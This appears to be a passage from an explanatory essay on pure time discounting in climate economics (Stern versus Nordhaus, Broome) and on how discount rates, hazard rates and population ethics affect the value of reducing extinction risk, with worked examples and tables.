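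But a high η also supports large transfers from rich to poor today. Stern imagines taking money from one person and giving it to another who consumes a fifth as much. If η is 2, the transfer is worthwhile even if 96% of the money is lost, and if η is 2.25, even if about 97% is lost. Few people who favour a high η for climate policy also favour redistribution on that scale. The model also treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich. Greaves points out that rich people would pay most of the cost of cutting emissions, while much of the benefit would go to the poorest people of the future, who may be barely richer than those who pay, or no richer at all. In that case, a high η could be a reason to cut emissions more.

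### The wrinkle

Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's assumptions lead to absurd results. In the 2007 article, he supposes that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will destroy 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's world consumption now to prevent this. In the draft, the wrinkle destroyed only 0.01% of consumption, and it was worth giving up 15% to prevent it.

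The published figure is easy to check. If η is 1, losing 0.1% of your consumption is equally bad for you however rich you are. At a pure discount rate of 0.1%, an endless series of equal yearly losses counts as much as a thousand years of undiscounted losses, and the delay until 2200 reduces this by less than a fifth. The remaining total is as bad as losing a little over half of one year's consumption.

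This result is uncomfortable, but it isn't clear that the low δ causes it. If we keep δ at 0.1% and Stern's growth rate of 1.3% but raise η to 2, the justified payment falls to about 0.5%, because the people who suffer the losses will be so much richer than we are. Nordhaus noted that Stern projected average consumption to grow from about $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200. Even severe climate damage would leave it at about $81,000. Anyone who finds it strange to make large sacrifices for such people can object to the low η and still count their wellbeing equally.

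### Markets or ethics

Nordhaus mainly objected to Stern's method. He thought δ and η should fit the returns people actually earn and the amounts they actually save. If capital returns 5% and consumption grows at 2%, we can choose δ = 3% and η = 1, or δ = 0 and η = 2.5, but choosing one number fixes the other. Stern's pair would imply that the world should save almost twice as much as it does. Nordhaus accused him of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and imposing his own ethics on everyone else.

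Broome answered in the *Scientific American* article that markets can't settle this question. Prices reveal the relative value of apples and oranges because that depends on people's tastes. How much future people's wellbeing matters is an ethical question, and people don't express their views on it when they take out a loan. He says the evidence shows that people often give their own future less weight when they borrow and lend. He attributes this to impatience, since few of us really believe our wellbeing matters less in old age. In 1992 he had found the evidence for such imprudence very thin, and he doesn't say what changed his mind. His main point doesn't depend on this evidence, because even a perfectly prudent saver is mostly making decisions about their own life.

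Broome also thinks the appeal to democracy is confused. Economists can only recommend a discount rate and defend it, and then the public decides. An economist who takes the rate from the market is making a recommendation too, but leaves the ethical part undefended.

Stern adds that there is no single market rate to copy. Over long periods, safe government bonds in Britain and the United States had paid about 1.5% after inflation, while shares had returned 6% or 7%. He also asks people to consider directly what a positive δ means. If δ is 2% a year, someone born in 1995 counts for half as much as someone born in 1960.

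Nordhaus does have a good argument that doesn't depend on what markets reveal. If other investments return 5%, making them would leave future people better off than spending the same money on a climate project that returns 3%. Greaves answers that two separate comparisons are involved. We use the Ramsey formula to judge whether a project is better than consuming the money now, and the return on capital to judge whether some other investment would be better still. A climate project could pass the first test and fail the second. But failing the second counts against the project only if the return allows for the damage the other investment does to the climate, and if someone would actually make that investment. Stern also doubts that the proceeds of other investments would buy future people as much protection as we could buy now, since environmental goods are likely to become much more expensive.

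More recent practice has moved towards Stern's pure rate, partly through Nordhaus's method of matching the figures to market rates. For its 2023 estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, the US Environmental Protection Agency used a δ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24 in its central case. It chose these values so that the goods rate would start at about 2%, in line with the yield on government bonds. Nordhaus had matched his to the return on capital, which is much higher. In the survey by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, the median economist and the median philosopher both chose pure rates closer to Stern's 0.1% than to the 1.5% Nordhaus used in 2007.

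## Valuing the far future and the risk of extinction

Stern's δ of 0.1% is a hazard rate, the yearly probability that humanity goes extinct. It implies about a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. A benefit due in a hundred years therefore counts for about 90% of its full value, because there may be nobody to receive it.

In the 1992 book, Broome keeps the risk of extinction out of the pure rate. He grants that extinction is, in a sense, a reason to discount later generations, since each is slightly less likely to exist than the one before. But his pure rate applies to histories known for certain, and he deals with uncertainty separately. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick similarly thought that the date at which people live could not affect the value of their happiness, but could make their existence less certain. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long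 Rate of Interest*, compare the risk of calamity to the risk that a borrower will default. They would include the risk of calamity in a project's uncertain payoff, separately from any preference for earlier benefits.

### When a hazard rate can stand in for a discount rate

Treating the hazard rate as part of δ is often harmless. Let S(t) be the probability that humanity survives to year t, let w(t) be the world's wellbeing in that year if it does, and let x be the value we give to a year in which nobody exists. The expected value of year t is

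S(t) × w(t) + (1 − S(t)) × x.

Suppose we are choosing between two road schemes, A and B, neither of which affects the chance of extinction. The terms containing x are the same for both, so they cancel, and the difference between the schemes in year t is S(t) × [w_A(t) − w_B(t)]. If the hazard rate is constant at h, then S(t) is e^(−ht), and the sum has the same form as if we discounted wellbeing at the rate h.

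Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, sets two conditions for this shortcut. The policy must not affect the probability of the event, and once the event has happened, the rest of the future must have the same value whichever policy we chose. A plague unrelated to the climate could meet the first condition but fail the second, because climate policy might affect how many people could be infected. Broome would rather list the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal, but points out that his shortcut lets the analyst avoid putting a value on extinction.

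A project to prevent extinction fails the first condition because its purpose is to change the probability of survival. If it raises that probability from S_B to S_A and changes nothing else, it is worth [S_A(t) − S_B(t)] × [w(t) − x] in year t. An analyst who applied the same fixed hazard rate with and without the project would make the first bracket zero and find the project worthless. Also, x no longer cancels, so the analyst has to decide how bad it is for nobody to exist.

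### What removing a 1% risk is worth

Suppose the world's wellbeing stays at its present level for as long as humanity survives, the hazard rate h is 0.1% a year, and a year without people has a value of zero. The expected future is worth 1/h, or 1,000 years of the world's present wellbeing. Now suppose we also face a one-off 1% chance of extinction today and can remove it. With no pure discounting, removing it is worth 1% of 1,000 years, or 10 years of the world's present wellbeing.

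If we also discount wellbeing at a pure rate δ, the future is worth 1/(h + δ) years. At a δ of 1%, that is about 91 years, and removing the risk is worth only 0.9 years. If an analyst wrongly applied a 3% goods rate to wellbeing, the value of removing the risk would come out as 0.3 years.

The goods rate is the wrong rate for valuing extinction because it measures how much less an extra sack of rice does for someone richer. Extinction prevents whole lives, and if growth would make those lives better, the loss is greater. The philosopher Toby Ord makes much the same objection in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020). He sets the pure rate at zero and discounts only for the chance of catastrophe, which he expects to vary over time, partly because we may be able to reduce it.

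The table below shows how many years of the world's wellbeing we gain by removing the 1% risk if the yearly hazard is 0.1% for the first century and then changes.

| Hazard after the first century | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | 3% goods rate, wrongly applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.01% | 91 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Stays at 0.1% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Rises to 1% | 1.9 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

If we don't discount wellbeing, humanity's safety in the distant future matters more than almost anything else, but it hardly matters if we discount wellbeing at 1% a year.

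The philosopher David Thorstad has used this sensitivity to question whether reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. If we removed all risk for one century and the old hazard then returned, we would gain a hundred years of wellbeing, whether the yearly hazard is 0.1% or 1%, because after the safe century we would be back where we are now. That gain is large but not astronomical. For it to be much larger, we have to assume that the risk will soon fall very low and stay there, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is weak.

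He may be right about the evidence, but even a small chance of lasting safety changes the result. If the hazard has a 10% chance of falling to 0.01% after a century and otherwise stays at 0.1%, removing the 1% risk today is worth about 18 years instead of 10.

Brody and Hughston show how to average over many possible rates. They apply the method to people who disagree about discounting, but it works equally well for hazards. If we are certain that the hazard is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If we are uncertain about the hazard, and our estimates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1% a year, the chance is 1 in 11. The chance of surviving the next century is about the same in both cases, at 90% and 91% respectively. The exponential distribution is only one possible assumption, and a fairly hopeful one, since it gives a lot of weight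 to hazards near zero.

On that assumption, the expected future is infinitely long, and some economists have used infinite futures to argue for pure discounting. In an example Broome takes from Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, humanity will last forever but has a fixed stock of resources. If we halve the rate at which we use them, they will last twice as long, and because of diminishing marginal value, each generation will get more than half the benefit it got before. Halving the rate is therefore always an improvement, yet never using the resources would be the worst choice. Broome thinks this could be a real difficulty with infinite futures, since there would be no best choice and we might have to settle for one that is good enough, but he doesn't think it shows that later people count for less.

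### Catastrophes and market prices

We can't avoid these questions by using market rates. Broome's objection that prices measure only small changes is strongest for extinction, which would remove every good and everyone who valued it.

A catastrophe that people survive causes another problem, because it can reverse the growth that justified discounting goods. Suppose a disaster halves everyone's consumption over fifty years. If η is 2, an extra unit of food will then bring four times as much wellbeing as it does today. At a market rate of 5%, $100 worth of food delivered in fifty years counts as $8.72, but if the disaster happens it should count as $400. Even if the disaster has only a 5% chance of happening, it contributes $20 to the expected value of the food. That is more than twice the $8.72 given by discounting at the market rate, which is meant to cover all possible futures.

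### Favouring the generations nearest to us

The best argument for some pure discounting is Arrow's, that we may favour people who are close to us. The next two generations will be our children and grandchildren, and later ones will be more and more distantly related to us. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, calls this "discounting for kinship". Stern, from whom Mogensen takes his title, thought this was the only ethical argument for a positive δ that had some force. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also argue that our concern should decline with time, appealing to equality as well as to special duties.

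In 1992 Broome thought the only argument for pure discounting with any validity was that we have closer ties to nearer generations, but he accepted two limits that Parfit had placed on it. First, we owe some concern to any stranger, so the weight we give to distant generations can't keep falling towards zero, as it does at a constant discount rate. Second, special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Parfit imagines that the US government plans a nuclear test and predicts that the fallout will kill several people. He says it would be wrong to move the test to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners. Broome thinks our emissions may harm our successors just as gravely, and that our closer ties to our children don't justify giving less weight to harms to later generations.

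Mogensen has two answers. The first is that any major climate policy will affect which people meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody then alive would have existed if we had chosen a different policy. On some accounts we can't have harmed these people, because we haven't made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

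He also thinks special ties matter even when the harms are grave. Many people think you may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. If the one were your own child, your reasons against doing so would be much stronger.

The trolley example seems to show only that we have a stronger reason not to kill our own children, but Mogensen needs us to have a weaker reason not to kill strangers. If the trolley were heading for your child, many of us would still think it wrong for you to turn it onto someone else's child.

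The non-identity problem is more awkward for Broome, because he uses it himself in the handbook chapter. He doubts that we do future people an injustice by leaving them a worse world if they would never have existed in a better one. He concludes that our duty to them is probably a duty to do good, which can still be a strict duty. But this makes it harder for him to rely on a special rule against inflicting harm. His case then depends more on his later argument that a government that favours the living will predictably change its mind.

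Mogensen replies that a society is made up of different people at different times, so we shouldn't expect it to be as consistent as one person. This is plausible for generations living centuries apart, but less so in Broome's own example, where a government condemns its policy after only three years, when most of its citizens are the same people.

Kinship wouldn't justify much discounting anyway. Mogensen accepts that we should never count our own descendants for less than strangers alive today. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, one of us would count for as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now. We would then also have to count one of us for more than 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks takes clan loyalty too far. Kinship also gives people in rich countries no reason to prefer helping the poor abroad today to helping the poor abroad in a century, since both groups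 are strangers to them.

Mogensen thinks this last limit largely disappears when humanity acts as a whole, as it might on climate change. He imagines two parents who can save two of three drowning people only by working together. Each has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither parent has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, humanity may together have most reason to care about the next generation, because its members are all somebody's children.

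Even if we accept this, the lower limit on our concern makes a large difference to the extinction example. Suppose we never give a future person less than a tenth of the weight of a living one. Removing the 1% risk is then worth at least one year of the world's wellbeing if the hazard stays at 0.1%, and at least nine years if it falls to 0.01% after a century. With a constant δ of 1%, removing the risk is worth less than one year in both cases.

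### Whether the absence of future people is a loss

The example has so far treated every missing year of wellbeing as a loss, but this doesn't follow from a pure rate of zero. A zero rate means we count people equally whenever they live, but whether it is bad if they never live at all is a separate question.

Many of us feel that, within some range of wellbeing, adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, we are "neutral about making happy people". On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss. If people alive today have forty years left on average, removing the 1% risk of extinction is worth about 0.4 years of the world's wellbeing instead of 10. Accepting neutrality therefore changes the value more than a δ of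 1% does.

In the handbook chapter, Broome argues that we can't simply ignore added people. Suppose that adding someone within the neutral range is exactly as good as not adding them. Then a world with an extra person who has a fairly good life is as good as the present world, and so is a world where the same person has a better life within that range. This implies that the two larger worlds are equally good, but they can't be, because the second is better for the extra person and worse for nobody.

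A defender of neutrality might say instead that the larger world is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, without being exactly as good. Broome's reply uses three worlds that differ only in the wellbeing of two people, to which we can give illustrative numbers:

| | Existing person | Added person |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 5 | does not exist |
| World B | 5 | 1 |
| World C | 4 | 4 |

C is better than B, since it has more wellbeing and shares it more equally. If we ignore the added person, A is better than C, because the existing person is better off in A. It follows that A is better than B. But B only adds someone whose wellbeing is within the neutral range, so A shouldn't be better than B. Ignoring added people therefore contradicts the intuition meant to justify it.

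Neutrality of this kind also implies, strangely, that C can't be worse than A, because C is better than B and B is no worse than A. Yet the only change from A to C that was supposed to matter was a loss to the existing person. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because adding someone can cancel out a harm to someone else. Similarly, a climate policy might save many lives, but its effect on the size of the population could cancel out that benefit.

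For these reasons Broome develops a theory with a single neutral level of lifetime wellbeing, u. In its simplest form, the value of the world is the sum of w − u for everyone who ever lives, where w is a person's lifetime wellbeing, so a life makes the world better if it is above u and worse if it is below. If u is zero, removing the 1% risk is still worth 10 years of the world's wellbeing. If u is four fifths of the average person's wellbeing, the gain falls to 2 years. If most future lives would be below u, the world would be better without them.

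Broome doesn't say what the neutral level u is. If we set it very low, an enormous number of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number with excellent lives, a result Parfit called repugnant. If we set it high, we have to say that it is bad to create many people who would be glad to be alive. Broome also allows that there may be a range of neutral levels, in which case one world is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. So although his argument against ignoring future people is convincing, we can't use it to work out how much worse the world would be without them.

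### Cost-benefit studies of extinction risk

A cost-benefit study can recommend heavy spending to prevent extinction without answering this question. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones argued that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its national income a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it placed no value on future generations. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

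The pure discount rate between generations makes no difference to this result, because later generations already count for nothing in it. The result depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the spending would remove. It also depends on how we extend the $10 million figure to a risk as large as 1%, since that figure comes from what people pay to avoid very small risks.

Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, count all generations equally, with no pure discounting. Parfit had argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction removes all future generations. Alexandrie and Eden reply that in standard population models other disasters have permanent effects too. If population always grows by the same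 percentage, killing 99% of people leaves every later generation at 1% of the size it would have been, so the first 99% of the deaths cause 99% of the loss. But if the population recovered within a few centuries, as Europe's did after the Black Death, Parfit's comparison would still hold.

The discount rate doesn't affect Alexandrie and Eden's comparison in this simple model, since saving 1% of the population and removing a 1% chance of extinction both add the same fraction to every future year. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord looks for comparisons like this that people can agree on whatever they think about discounting. The rate is decisive when we compare preventing extinction with something that helps only people alive today.
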